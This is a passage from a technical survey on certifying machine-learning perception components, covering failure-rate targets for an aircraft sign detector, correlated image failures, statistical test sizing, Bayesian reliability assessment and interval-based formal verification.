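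*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) gives invented targets for an aircraft that uses a camera to find the runway. Losing the aircraft's heading would be catastrophic, so the limit on its probability is 10⁻⁹ per approach. A failure by the neural network to detect the runway is only "major", with a limit of 10⁻⁴. The network does not operate the controls, and conventional systems monitor and restrict its output.

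The same kind of network can therefore have a loose target in one system and a strict one in another. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a network that reads airport signs. If the network only displays the signs to the pilot, a failure has minor effects and assurance level D is enough (A is the strictest). If its output feeds directly into autonomous control, the required level rises to B or A, depending on the category of aircraft.

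Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that engineers have so far given numerical targets only to hardware. For software, they set an assurance level, aviation's version of an integrity level, without assigning a failure probability. Pai expects aviation rules to require both an assurance level and a numerical target for learned components.

### The braking system's target

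Pai's example is an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground. A forward-facing camera films the taxiway, and a neural network searches each image for No Entry signs, which mark restricted areas of an airport. When the software confirms a sign, a controller alerts the crew. The controller can also brake automatically, but Pai leaves this function out. The pilot therefore remains the main protection against entering a restricted area, and the alert is a backup in case the pilot is distracted, so a missing alert counts as a minor failure, with a target of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

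In the original safety assessment, *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (2024), Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues used a fault tree to divide the target among the possible causes. This limited the network's misses to 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, about a tenth of the total, because the target of 10⁻³ per hour amounts to 4 × 10⁻³ over the four-hour flight they assumed. They also assumed that an aircraft encounters two No Entry signs on an average flight, so they halved the limit to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

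Pai states this last figure both per flight and per taxi operation, but the halving makes sense only if the figure applies to each sign. If the system misses each of two signs with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴, it will miss one on about 4 × 10⁻⁴ of flights. The calculations below therefore use 2 × 10⁻⁴ as the limit per sign.

Pai keeps these numbers but corrects the fault tree. Dmitriev and colleagues treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function, as if a device had stopped working, but the network can also fail to recognise the sign when every device works. Pai's tree includes this poor performance as a basic event, whereas the basic events in a conventional aviation fault tree are all hardware failures.

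### From one sign to twelve images

The camera keeps filming as the aircraft approaches a sign, so the network has several chances to detect it. The number of chances depends on the time left before the pilot has to react. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and the network may have to detect a sign from 85 metres away. The pilot takes three seconds to react, during which the aircraft travels 46 metres, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20 metres. This leaves 19 metres, which the aircraft covers in about 1.2 seconds. The assessment's detection window contains 12 images, which fits a rate of about ten per second.

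The software counts the detections in the window. Pai sets the confirmation threshold at six, in any order, so the system misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more images. Suppose that the network fails on each image with probability p, and that the images fail independently of each other. The probability of missing the sign is then given by the binomial distribution:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

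Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. There are 792 ways to choose seven images, so if p is 0.1, the probability of exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Adding the probabilities of eight to twelve misses gives a total of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target. If p is 0.2, the total is about 4 × 10⁻³, which is 20 times the target. Doubling the miss rate per image therefore makes a missed sign almost 80 times as likely.

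The result equals the target when p is about 0.124. Pai makes this the network's highest acceptable true miss rate and requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 in testing, which leaves some room for measurement error. This means a recall of at least 90% on images that contain a sign, which is a modest requirement for a modern detector. It is low because the network has twelve chances and the failure is only minor.

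Other combinations would also work. Pai considers thresholds from five to seven detections, with miss rates per image between about 0.09 and 0.18. A lower threshold allows a higher miss rate but makes false alerts more likely. For example, if the network wrongly detects a sign in 5% of images where there is none, and these errors are independent, a threshold of six gives a false alert in about one window in 90,000, compared with one in 5,400 for a threshold of five. Pai acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic because the derivation does not include false alerts.

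Dmitriev and colleagues used a different distribution and chose a threshold of five and a miss rate of up to 0.19. In the binomial formula, these values give a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, twice the target. Two teams can therefore start with the same hazard and safety target, yet one can allow almost twice as many misses per image as the other.

### When images fail together

The low figures in this calculation depend heavily on the assumption that misses on the twelve images are independent. With the same threshold, a network that misses 2% of images would appear to miss only one sign in a billion. A single camera cannot plausibly be that reliable, since one patch of dirt on the lens could affect all twelve images.

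Fog can have the same effect. Suppose it hides the sign in all 12 images in 0.1% of encounters, and the network otherwise misses each image independently with a probability of 10%. Fog alone then gives a failure probability of 10⁻³, five times the target. The average miss rate per image rises only from 10% to 10.1%, still below the 12.4% that the binomial calculation allows, so a team that measured only this average would not notice the problem.

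| Illustrative assumption | Probability of missing a sign | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses, 10% of images | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | A quarter |
| Independent misses, 20% of images | 4 × 10⁻³ | 20 times |
| Independent misses, 10% of images, plus fog in 0.1% of encounters | 1.05 × 10⁻³ | 5 times |
| The network misses all 12 images or none, 10% of the time | 0.1 | 500 times |

Under these assumptions, fog could hide the sign in no more than about one encounter in 6,700 before the system exceeded its target.

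Fog can cause trouble without hiding a sign completely. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested an object detector on images from cars. It found 65% of the people overall, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Twenty-two cases are too few for a precise estimate, but a drop of this size would matter for the braking system. If the system's network detected the sign in only 25% of foggy images, the system would confirm about one foggy sign in 20, even if the misses within the fog were independent.

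Pai acknowledges that consecutive images of the same scene are not independent, so the binomial model's conditions do not hold. Pai still uses the model to set requirements, arguing that they meet the target by construction. Engineers must then verify the finished component on realistic image sequences, without assuming independence.

Whether this is safe depends on which requirement the engineers verify. Pai requires the component to miss fewer than 2 signs in 10,000 and the network to miss at most 10% of images. If the network's misses cluster in fog, it can meet the per-image limit while the component far exceeds the per-sign limit. The fog example has almost the same average miss rate as the random case but a failure probability about 20 times as high. This counts against Pai's description of the requirements as the "tolerable worst-case", which relies on the argument that random behaviour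 lies between perfect detection and consistent failure. The per-image limit is still a useful goal for developers, but only tests of whole encounters can confirm that the target is met, and these require far more data.

Another of Pai's requirements could help reveal clustering. It limits the share of misses in a window to 18.7%, which is one standard deviation above the average for a network that misses 10% of images. Even with independent misses, such a network would exceed this limit in about one window in nine, so the limit would make a poor pass mark. But if many more than one in nine windows exceed it, the misses are probably clustered.

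If a network cannot meet its share of the target, the system's design has to change. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* recommends comparing the model's error rate with the acceptable risk. If the error rate is far higher, more careful development won't reduce it enough, and the system needs an independent safeguard to filter out the errors. If the two are similar, the model can act directly on a safety function, but its errors and ordinary engineering faults together must stay within the acceptable risk. Ordinary faults dominate only when the error rate is far lower, and existing standards are then sufficient.

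A warning based on the aircraft's satellite position and an airport map could back up a sign detector that fails in fog, because the warning would not depend on visibility. A second camera would be a poor safeguard because the same fog would affect it.

### Counting only hazardous errors

In the braking example, every missed image of a sign counts towards the failure. For a car's detector, many misses are harmless, but they still lower its recall and its mean average precision. Mean average precision, the usual benchmark score for object detectors, averages precision over different levels of recall and then over the classes of object. Neither score can therefore be converted into a crash rate.

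Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, propose risk-aware metrics, which count only the errors that can contribute to a hazard. They begin with a situation from the hazard analysis and work out which sequences of errors would cause a crash in it. They then write the probability of such a crash as a product:

P(crash) = P(situation) × P(error sequence, given the situation) × P(crash, given both)

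The network mainly affects the second factor. Salay and colleagues split this factor by viewing conditions, such as rain or crowded scenes, and then relate the sequence to errors in single frames. The risk-aware metric is the share of test frames from the relevant situation and viewing condition that have the hazardous error.

They apply the method to the stopped car example from the opening section, where a crash requires at least 14 missed frames. Their detector uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. They count only failures to detect the car directly ahead as errors.

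| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Share of frames with a hazardous miss | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit with 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Upper limit for 14 or more misses in one approach | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

Crowded scenes make up about 4% of driving in this study but account for almost 90% of the combined limit for this hazard. The detector's measured miss rate was slightly lower in crowded scenes than in ordinary ones. The upper limit is high because the test set had only 67 crowded frames, so the team first needs more test data. The team could not have learned this from recall over the whole test set.

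For this one hazard, Salay and colleagues calculate a crash probability of at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, or per tenth of a second of driving. Over an hour, this adds up to about 0.008, or one crash in about 126 hours. The actual rate should be much lower, because the calculation assumes a stopped car at every intersection and treats any 14 misses in an approach as a crash, even if the tracker would have bridged them. Still, the result would not support a claim that the car is safe. For that, the team would need more data or less pessimistic assumptions, and perhaps a better detector.

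The calculation also assumes that misses are independent from frame to frame. Salay and colleagues note that this may hold for errors caused by rain or snow, but if the detector misses a car because of its unusual shape or reflective surface, it will probably keep missing it until the crash. They therefore recommend a separate formula for unusual cars, for which the probability of a crash may be close to the probability of the first miss.

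Risk-aware metrics depend on the rest of the car. Weaker brakes or a tracker that drops objects sooner would change the number of misses needed for a crash, and so the miss rate the car can tolerate. The metrics also leave out any hazardous situation that nobody has listed. Salay and colleagues reserve part of the risk budget for these situations. They suggest basing the reserve on a US catalogue of crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, but the remaining 0.6% is a fair estimate only if automated cars crash in the same ways as human drivers. Automated cars may well have new kinds of crash, so the reserve could be too small.

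### Whether a deterministic model has a failure probability

All of these calculations assign a failure probability to a trained network. Many safety engineers object because a network that no longer learns is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same output. Khlaaf's objection to fault trees for AI, described in the previous section, rests on this point. The main standards also treat software errors as systematic, with causes that engineers have to remove. Kaindl and Kramer (2020) note in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* that neither ISO 26262 nor the general industrial standard IEC 61508 requires a failure probability for ordinary software.

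Pai answers that the randomness is in the inputs. Nobody can predict which image the camera will take next, but some images are more common than others. The network's failure probability is the total probability of all the inputs on which it is wrong:

P(failure) = Σ P(x) × e(x), summed over all inputs x

Here P(x) is the probability that input x occurs in use, and e(x) is 1 if the network is wrong on x and 0 if it is right. Suppose a network misses every snow-covered sign and no others. Its failure probability is 1% at an airport where 1% of encounters involve a snow-covered sign, and 10% at an airport where 10% do. Nothing in the network is random, but its failure probability is well defined once the airport is chosen.

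*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* offers a different defence, arguing that learned models have random errors as well as systematic ones, partly because slightly different training data would have produced a slightly different model. This argument is weaker for a system already in use, because every aircraft of the same type may carry the same trained network, whose errors no longer vary with the training data.

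Kaindl and Kramer believe that probabilities could make the safety argument for a learned classifier stronger than the usual one for ordinary software, where engineers rely on a rigorous development process and rarely calculate a failure rate. They propose using theoretical limits on how much worse a model can perform on new data than on its training data. But they acknowledge that the limits available for deep networks were still orders of magnitude away from the measured errors. The theory also assumes that the training data come from the same distribution as the inputs in use.

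This assumption is the main problem with Pai's definition too, because using it requires knowing P(x). Durand and colleagues require developers to list all the conditions in which the model will operate and the expected proportion of each. Some proportions are easy to find. Salay and colleagues suggest weather records for rain and sales figures for the colours and shapes of cars. It is much harder to estimate how often a vehicle will block part of a sign, and nobody can look up the frequency of a condition that is missing from the list.

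The proportions also change, for example when an airport replaces its signs or an airline begins flying to places with more snow. Pai accepts that the failure probability is constant only while the inputs keep the same distribution, and recommends considering how long that will last. Kaindl and Kramer compare the problem to hardware that fails at different rates at different temperatures, and suggest separate models for a Californian highway and an old Italian city. They leave recognising such changes during operation to future work.

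Herd and colleagues argue that a learned component can rarely be modelled adequately as a series of independent trials with a single failure probability. They estimate a separate probability for each combination of conditions, such as fog at night, and weight these by how often each combination occurs. In their tests, the combined estimate had the same average as the single figure, but about 21 times as much uncertainty for detecting people. Most of the data came from common conditions, and the single figure did not reflect how little was known about the rare ones. The whole test set contained only one case of a truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it.

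Their approach depends on the failure rate being roughly constant within each combination and on having enough data for every one. If someone mistakenly files results from clear days under fog, the detector will appear to perform better in fog than it does. With only 22 cases in that group, a few such mistakes could change the estimate considerably.

Pai's definition is mathematically sound, and it resolves the objection that a deterministic model can have no failure probability. The objection about unknown and changing inputs is more serious, because it affects every number that engineers derive from the definition. Engineers can reduce this problem by stating a failure rate for each important condition and how often they assumed each condition occurs. Staff at an airport with twice as much fog can then recalculate the overall rate, and operators can restrict the system in conditions where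 the rate is too high or there is too little data.

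## Estimating a model's failure rate from test data

Once engineers have set a limit on a component's failure rate, they need data to show that the component stays below it. For the aircraft braking system described above, the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per encounter. Engineers run the finished component on a held-out test set (examples not used in training), count the failures and calculate how high the true rate could still be. This calculation works only if the examples resemble a random sample of what the component will meet in service.

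### What the test set needs

*Verification of the learned model*, a University of York guidance page on robots and autonomous systems, requires test data that do not overlap with the training data and evidence for every defined operating scenario. Removing duplicate images is not enough to prevent overlap. If half the images from one filmed approach to a sign are used for training, testing on the other half measures little more than memorization. Dividing the data by recording is safer, and dividing it by airport is better still. The labels must also be correct, and each condition should be weighted by how often it occurs in use.

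Few image collections meet that last requirement. According to *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024), dataset creators usually choose a list of classes, often decide how many images each should have, and fill the classes from search engines or their own cameras. Statisticians call this quota sampling. The creators fix the size of each group but fill it with whichever images are convenient, so sunny scenes may be more likely to get in than dark ones. When researchers used the original process to build new test sets for two standard image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, existing classifiers did much worse on them than on the original ones.

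Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that held-out test sets have little statistical foundation and that larger ones will not help. As part of their argument, they compare the size of a test set with the number of photographs a camera could take, which they put at 10⁴⁰⁰ or more. That comparison is weak because the precision of a random sample depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the population. Their objection to how people select the images is much stronger, because even a million conveniently collected photographs of signs in clear weather provide almost no evidence about how a model performs in fog.

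They allow an exception for a hospital whose images change little from year to year: all the X-rays it takes in a year can serve as a random sample for that hospital. An airline could likewise record every encounter with a No Entry sign for a year and draw its test cases at random from these records, but the result would apply only to the airports the airline serves.

### One model, two failure rates

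An operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Suppose a sign detector misses 1 sign in 10,000 by day and 1 in 1,000 at night, and two airports use it.

| Condition | Miss rate | Share of encounters, airport A | Share of encounters, airport B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.0001 | 90% | 50% |
| Night | 0.001 | 10% | 50% |
| Overall miss rate | | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

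For airport A, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00019, which just meets the limit. At airport B, the same detector misses almost three times as many signs as the limit allows. The detector meets the limit only where less than about 11% of encounters happen at night.

A test set with equal numbers of day and night images would give the wrong failure rate for airport A unless the engineers reweighted it, counting each day image 1.8 times and each night image 0.2 times. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that existing test cases often do not follow the profile. It proposes describing the operating domain as a probability distribution and drawing test cases from it at random.

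The effect can be much larger for general-purpose models. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asked four questions of the first kind for every one of the second would get right answers 84% of the time, and a user with the opposite mix would get them 62% of the time. The evaluation used illustrative mixes because nobody had measured the real ones.

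### How many passes are enough

If a component fails with probability p on each test, and the tests are independent, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers who want to exclude a failure rate of p choose n so that a component this bad would pass them all with a probability of at most a. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = a and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(a) / ln(1 − p)

The confidence is 1 − a. For p = 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 95% confidence, n is 14,978 passes without a failure. The rule of three gives nearly the same result, 15,000. Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p, n is roughly 3/p.

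The 95% refers to the test procedure, in which a component with a failure rate at or above the limit would pass at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that this particular component's failure rate is below the limit.

If the plan allows one failure, the probability of no failure and the probability of exactly one must add up to a:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = a

Allowing one failure raises n to about 23,700, and allowing two raises it to about 31,500. The team has to choose how many failures to allow before it starts testing. If it aims for 15,000 tests without a failure, sees one failure and then extends the test to 23,700, a component whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has two chances to pass and does so 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) avoids this problem with confidence bounds that remain valid whenever the tester stops,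 though they require somewhat more tests.

A zero-failure test also rejects many good components. A detector that misses 1 sign in 10,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 15,000 encounters without a miss. For an 80% chance of passing, the team would need a test of about 100,000 encounters that allows around a dozen misses. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the same kind of bound to control policies learned by trial and error, likewise finds that the number of tests grows rapidly as the observed failure rate nears the limit. A looser claim needs far fewer trials, and 45 without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence.

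After a failure, a team will often want to retrain the network. The retrained network is a different model, so the count starts again from zero.

### Why video frames do not count separately

The formula requires independent tests, and the standard test plans in the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Reliability testing* (2020) also assume independent trials. But neighbouring camera frames tend to succeed or fail together, as in the fog example above. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 15,000 images in 25 minutes, so a network that handles 15,000 images correctly may have been tested on only one taxi route in one kind of weather.

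Engineers therefore have to decide what counts as one test. Pai sets the braking system's limit per sign, so an approach to a sign, with its 12 images, counts as one test. The 15,000 tests then require 180,000 images and, at two signs per flight, 7,500 flights. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which deals with laser-based object detection, the unit can be a frame or a recorded sequence, provided that engineers can treat each one as an independent draw.

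Whole encounters can still depend on each other if they involve the same sign or the same week of clear weather. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculate that if an assessor has some doubt about independence, the lowest confidence they could justify rises at first as failure-free results accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero. This is because even a bad classifier may produce a very long run of successes if easy conditions can persist for a long time. Few assessors would assume this worst case, but it is a good reason to spread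 tests over many airports and seasons instead of making each recording longer.

### Weak subgroups

In slice testing, engineers calculate the failure rate separately for each subgroup, or slice, of the data. A slice can be narrow. One example from Salako and Muhammad covers dry, daytime city driving at intersections with traffic lights, at speeds of 10 to 15 metres per second and with a single software version.

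SMIRK's overall recall was high even though it performed poorly on partly hidden pedestrians. *TestifAI* (2026) describes tests that alter images in controlled ways, such as rotating them, and scores a classifier on each kind of change as well as on all of them together. Goldman and Tsotsos cite gender classifiers that performed much better on lighter male faces than on darker female ones.

Slices of the test data are often too small to establish a low miss rate. If 1% of encounters occur in fog, a test with 15,000 encounters includes about 150 foggy ones. Even if the detector misses none of these, the test rules out only miss rates above 2% in fog. The overall claim still holds for this profile, because a 2% miss rate in 1% of encounters adds only 2 × 10⁻⁴ to the overall miss rate. But at an airport with ten times as much fog, the detector could miss signs at ten times the permitted rate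 and still be consistent with the test results.

The zero-failure number applies to each condition separately, so showing a rate below 2 × 10⁻⁴ in each of ten conditions takes 150,000 encounters. Giving each condition a share of the overall limit needs fewer encounters. If the team allots a tenth of the limit to fog, the detector may miss up to 0.2% of foggy signs, and about 1,500 encounters in fog without a miss are enough. However, a crew in fog could then face ten times the average risk, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable.

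When engineers search hundreds of small slices of the test data, a few will have several failures by chance. Engineers should therefore confirm a suspected weakness on new data. If the weakness could be hazardous, restricting the system's use in the meantime is sensible.

### Wrong labels and reused tests

A component at the limit would fail about three times in 15,000 encounters. If annotators mislabel even 1% of the encounters, 150 labels are wrong. Many of these will appear as disagreements with the network, which people can recheck. The dangerous label errors are those that match the network's own, because the test counts them as correct results. This can happen when a sign is so faint in fog that both the annotator and the network overlook it. If half of the network's misses are hidden this way, 15,000 encounters with no recorded failure show only that the true rate is below 4 × 10⁻⁴.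 Labels from a different source, such as the aircraft's position on an airport map, would expose more of these errors.

When a safety monitor can intervene, it may be impossible to observe whether its decision was right. If the monitor makes a car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad recommend using data logged before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it, but this depends on a simulation. Their own calculations assume that every label is correct.

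A test set also loses value each time a team uses it to make a decision. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a detector, each with a failure rate exactly at the allowed limit and an independent 5% chance of passing. The probability that at least one passes is 64%. Versions tested on the same images will not be fully independent, which lowers this figure, but the chosen version's result still looks better than it should. Adding the test images a network got wrong to its training data is worse, because the network can then pass the old test without having improved on other images. A separate team can prevent both problems by keeping the final test set sealed and using it only once, but engineers then need another set for everyday development.

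### Combining error rates from small regions

Ordinary testing checks a network only on the recorded examples. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues also test it on many slight variations of each one. They want to estimate the probability that the network misclassifies the next random input, and they do it in four steps:

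1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. The distance between the closest examples with different labels sets the maximum size.
2. Estimate how often inputs fall into each cell. The method places a small smooth hump on every recorded example and adds up the humps, a technique called kernel density estimation.
3. Generate random inputs within each cell and count how many the network gets wrong.
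4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its frequency and add the results.

The last step corresponds to the day and night calculation above, with many more conditions:

λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

Here λ is the probability of a misclassification, Opᵢ the share of inputs that fall into cell i, and λᵢ the network's error rate in that cell.

In the worked example, each input has two numbers, so it is a point in a square. The closest points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so the square is divided into 250 × 250 cells with sides of 0.004. The estimated failure probability is 0.0049. Without the weights it would be 0.0030, because most errors occur near the middle of the square, where inputs are most common.

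The error rate on ordinary test data was 0.018, almost four times the estimate. If the data follow the operational profile, as the method assumes, both figures should estimate the same quantity. Dong, Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the network's resistance to small changes. The third step may also contribute, because when a cell contains no recorded example, the method takes the network's most common output there as the correct label. A network that is wrong throughout an empty cell is therefore scored as having no errors in it.

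The published upper bound, 0.004899 with 97.5% confidence, also looks too low. The paper's formula gives this value only if 0.000004, which the results list as a variance, is a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound is about 0.0088. Both bounds are well below the measured test error.

#### The underwater vehicle

The main case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment and then returns to a docking cage. Its detector must recognise the cage and five other objects, including a pipe and an oil barrel. Each image has almost 200,000 numbers, far too many for a grid of cells. The researchers therefore trained a second network to compress each image to eight numbers and estimated frequencies in this smaller space. They tested the detector on random variations of a sample of images, changing each pixel value by up to 0.06, and weighted the error rates by the estimated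 frequencies.

They compared a normally trained detector with one that had undergone adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network.

| Average precision on test images | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Gas tank | 0.993 | 0.938 |
| Pipe | 0.971 | 0.914 |
| Docking cage | 0.911 | 0.715 |
| Floating ball | 0.909 | 0.883 |
| Gas canister | 0.874 | 0.843 |
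| Oil barrel | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| Mean of all six | 0.917 | 0.854 |

Adversarial training lowered the precision for every object, but it also lowered the estimated failure probability. A team that relied on that estimate alone might choose the detector that is much worse at finding its docking cage. The conflict is even clearer on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where adversarial training raised the ordinary test error from 8.5% to 16.3% but lowered the estimated failure probability from 31.5% to 9.7%. Which version is more reliable depends on whether random pixel changes resemble the variation in camera images during use. On a real ground robot that reads traffic signs, adversarial training reduced the mean precision from 0.99 to 0.80, and the researchers warn that a loss this large can make a detector less reliable overall.

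The case study cannot establish that the vehicle is reliable enough. Dong, Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing it with human divers and remote operators, but historical data on their performance are lacking. The researchers also acknowledge that several of the seven assumptions they list for the method are hard to justify. For example, training data often do not follow the operational profile, and inputs within a cell may not be evenly distributed. For images, the calculation also leaves out uncertainty in the frequencies and in each region's error rate. It covers only the classification of an object when it first appears, which keeps the inputs roughly independent but excludes errors in location, timing and tracking.

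The method is easier to check when the model has few inputs. For a hospital model that uses 11 values per patient to predict how severe COVID-19 will be in people with cancer, the method gave about the same estimate as 100,000 random samples.

Later work addresses separate parts of the problem. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) is a guide to the error rate within a small region, the quantity in the third step. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) extends reliability assessment to language models. The probabilistic model of the operating domain mentioned above addresses the frequencies in the second step, which are still the hardest to obtain for images.

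### Adding prior evidence

The zero-failure formula doesn't use what engineers knew before the test. In a Bayesian assessment, the assessor first states how likely each possible failure rate is, then updates this prior with the test results. The prior can draw on earlier tests, similar systems and the quality of the development process. Few assessors can justify a complete prior, so Salako and Muhammad use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor specifies only a few prior beliefs, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with them.

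Suppose that an assessor is confident to degree c that the failure rate is no higher than g, and wants to show that it is below a looser limit b. After n tests without a failure, the lowest justifiable confidence is

c(1 − g)ⁿ / [c(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − b)ⁿ]

For the sign detector, b is 2 × 10⁻⁴. If the assessor starts out 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁴, about 7,500 encounters without a failure raise the confidence that the rate is at most b to 95%. This is half as many encounters as before. With a starting confidence of 50%, the number is about 29,000, almost twice as many as before. With a starting confidence of 95%, no tests are necessary, because the prior alone provides the required confidence. An assessor should therefore publish the prior and the evidence for it, and repeat the calculation with less favourable values.

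A single failure can greatly reduce confidence in a component's reliability. In one of Salako and Muhammad's scenarios, an assessor is 90% confident that a car's safety monitor fails less than about once in 10¹⁰ decisions. The monitor makes 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions and then fails once. If the log does not record whether the failure was a false negative or a false positive, it takes about 10¹⁰ further successes to restore the lost confidence. If the log does record the type, it takes about 10¹³. If the prior evidence is weaker and leaves open the possibility that one type of error never occurs, no number of successes is enough.

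More detailed data can reduce confidence. If the assessor had thought false negatives might be impossible, seeing one rules out a favourable explanation for all the earlier successes. If the log records only "failure", the assessor can't tell whether this has happened, so a calculation that looks cautious can be too optimistic. Engineers should log the type of every failure, or calculate the result for each possible type and use the lowest confidence.

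### Rates that testing alone cannot show

Goldman and Tsotsos list the highest failure rates that the International Electrotechnical Commission accepts at its four safety integrity levels. For parts that operate only on demand, the zero-failure formula gives these numbers at 95% confidence:

| Safety integrity level | Highest failure rate per use | Clean tests required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻¹ | 29 |
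| 2 | 10⁻² | 299 |
| 3 | 10⁻³ | 2,995 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 |

A determined team could collect 30,000 independent, correctly labelled encounters, at least for common conditions. To show a failure rate of 10⁻⁶, it would need 3 million, and few teams could label that many carefully enough. For parts in continuous operation, the strictest level permits 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Showing this takes 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34 years for a fleet of 1,000 vehicles running nonstop. Any significant software update during those years would undermine the claim.

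The aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ requires 3 billion tests without a failure. A simulator might run that many, but the tests would establish only the failure rate in the simulator, and small differences from the real world could easily cause more than one failure in a billion. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* shows how proof can reduce the number of tests for ordinary programs. If engineers can prove that a program is correct for all but a thousandth of the inputs it meets in use, they need only 3 million tests without a failure, sampled from the remaining inputs. If the unproved share is below one in a billion, they don't need to test at all.

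## Formal proof and the search for worst-case errors

A failure rate is an average, so it can be very low even if a component fails badly on a few inputs. Engineers can check for such failures by trying to prove that no input within a stated range produces a wrong output (formal verification), or by using software to search for one that does (search-based testing).

### Failures between the test points

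Testers of physical systems often vary conditions such as speed and altitude in steps and estimate the performance between the steps. This method assumes that the system responds continuously and that the scatter at the tested points limits the error between them. It works for an aircraft because its behaviour mostly changes smoothly, and engineers know where it doesn't, for example near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense warns that learned models often break these assumptions, so such test plans tend to make the models look more predictable than they are. Engineers have no theory that predicts where a network's behaviour will change abruptly, and its failures can occur throughout the operating domain, not just at the edges.

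Suppose a team tests a pedestrian detector with a person at 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres and gets confidence scores of 0.95, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.86. A line through these points gives about 0.92 at 34 metres. But if a road marking lines up with the person's legs at that distance, the score might drop to 0.2, and the team could not predict this from the four results. Even if the team saw this failure on a drive, they might not be able to reproduce it, because the camera would never record exactly the same pixels again.

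The Department of Defense therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, with different methods.

### What a verifier tries to prove

In formal verification, engineers state a property, which consists of a region of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for every input in that region. A program called a verifier then tries to prove the property. It may find a proof, find a counterexample (an input in the region whose output breaks the condition), or run out of time without an answer.

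For image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness, which requires the network to give a correctly classified image the same class when every pixel value can change by up to a small amount ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so an ε of 8/255 means a change of up to 8 steps. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. If each can take 17 values (up to 8 steps down, up to 8 steps up, or no change), the region holds about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images. Nobody can test them all, so the verifier has to analyse the whole region at once.

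### A proof by hand

The simplest way to do this is interval bound propagation, which replaces every number in the network with a range. Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and three neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.6

Taking the maximum with 0, an operation known as ReLU, turns negative values into zero. Suppose a positive y means "brake" and the car should brake for every input in the region. The engineers want to prove that y is above 0 throughout the region.

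1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does h₁.
2. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. ReLU cuts off the negative part, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
3. The lowest possible y combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, which gives 0 − 1 + 0.6 = −0.4. The highest is 2 − 0 + 0.6 = 2.6.

The range from −0.4 to 2.6 includes negative values, so the proof fails even though the property is true. When x₁ is at least as large as x₂, y equals 2x₂ + 0.6, and otherwise it equals x₁ + x₂ + 0.6, so it never falls below 0.6. The lower bound is too loose because interval arithmetic treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, although both depend on the same inputs. It therefore combines h₁ = 0, which requires both inputs to be 0, with h₂ = 1, which requires x₁ to be 1.

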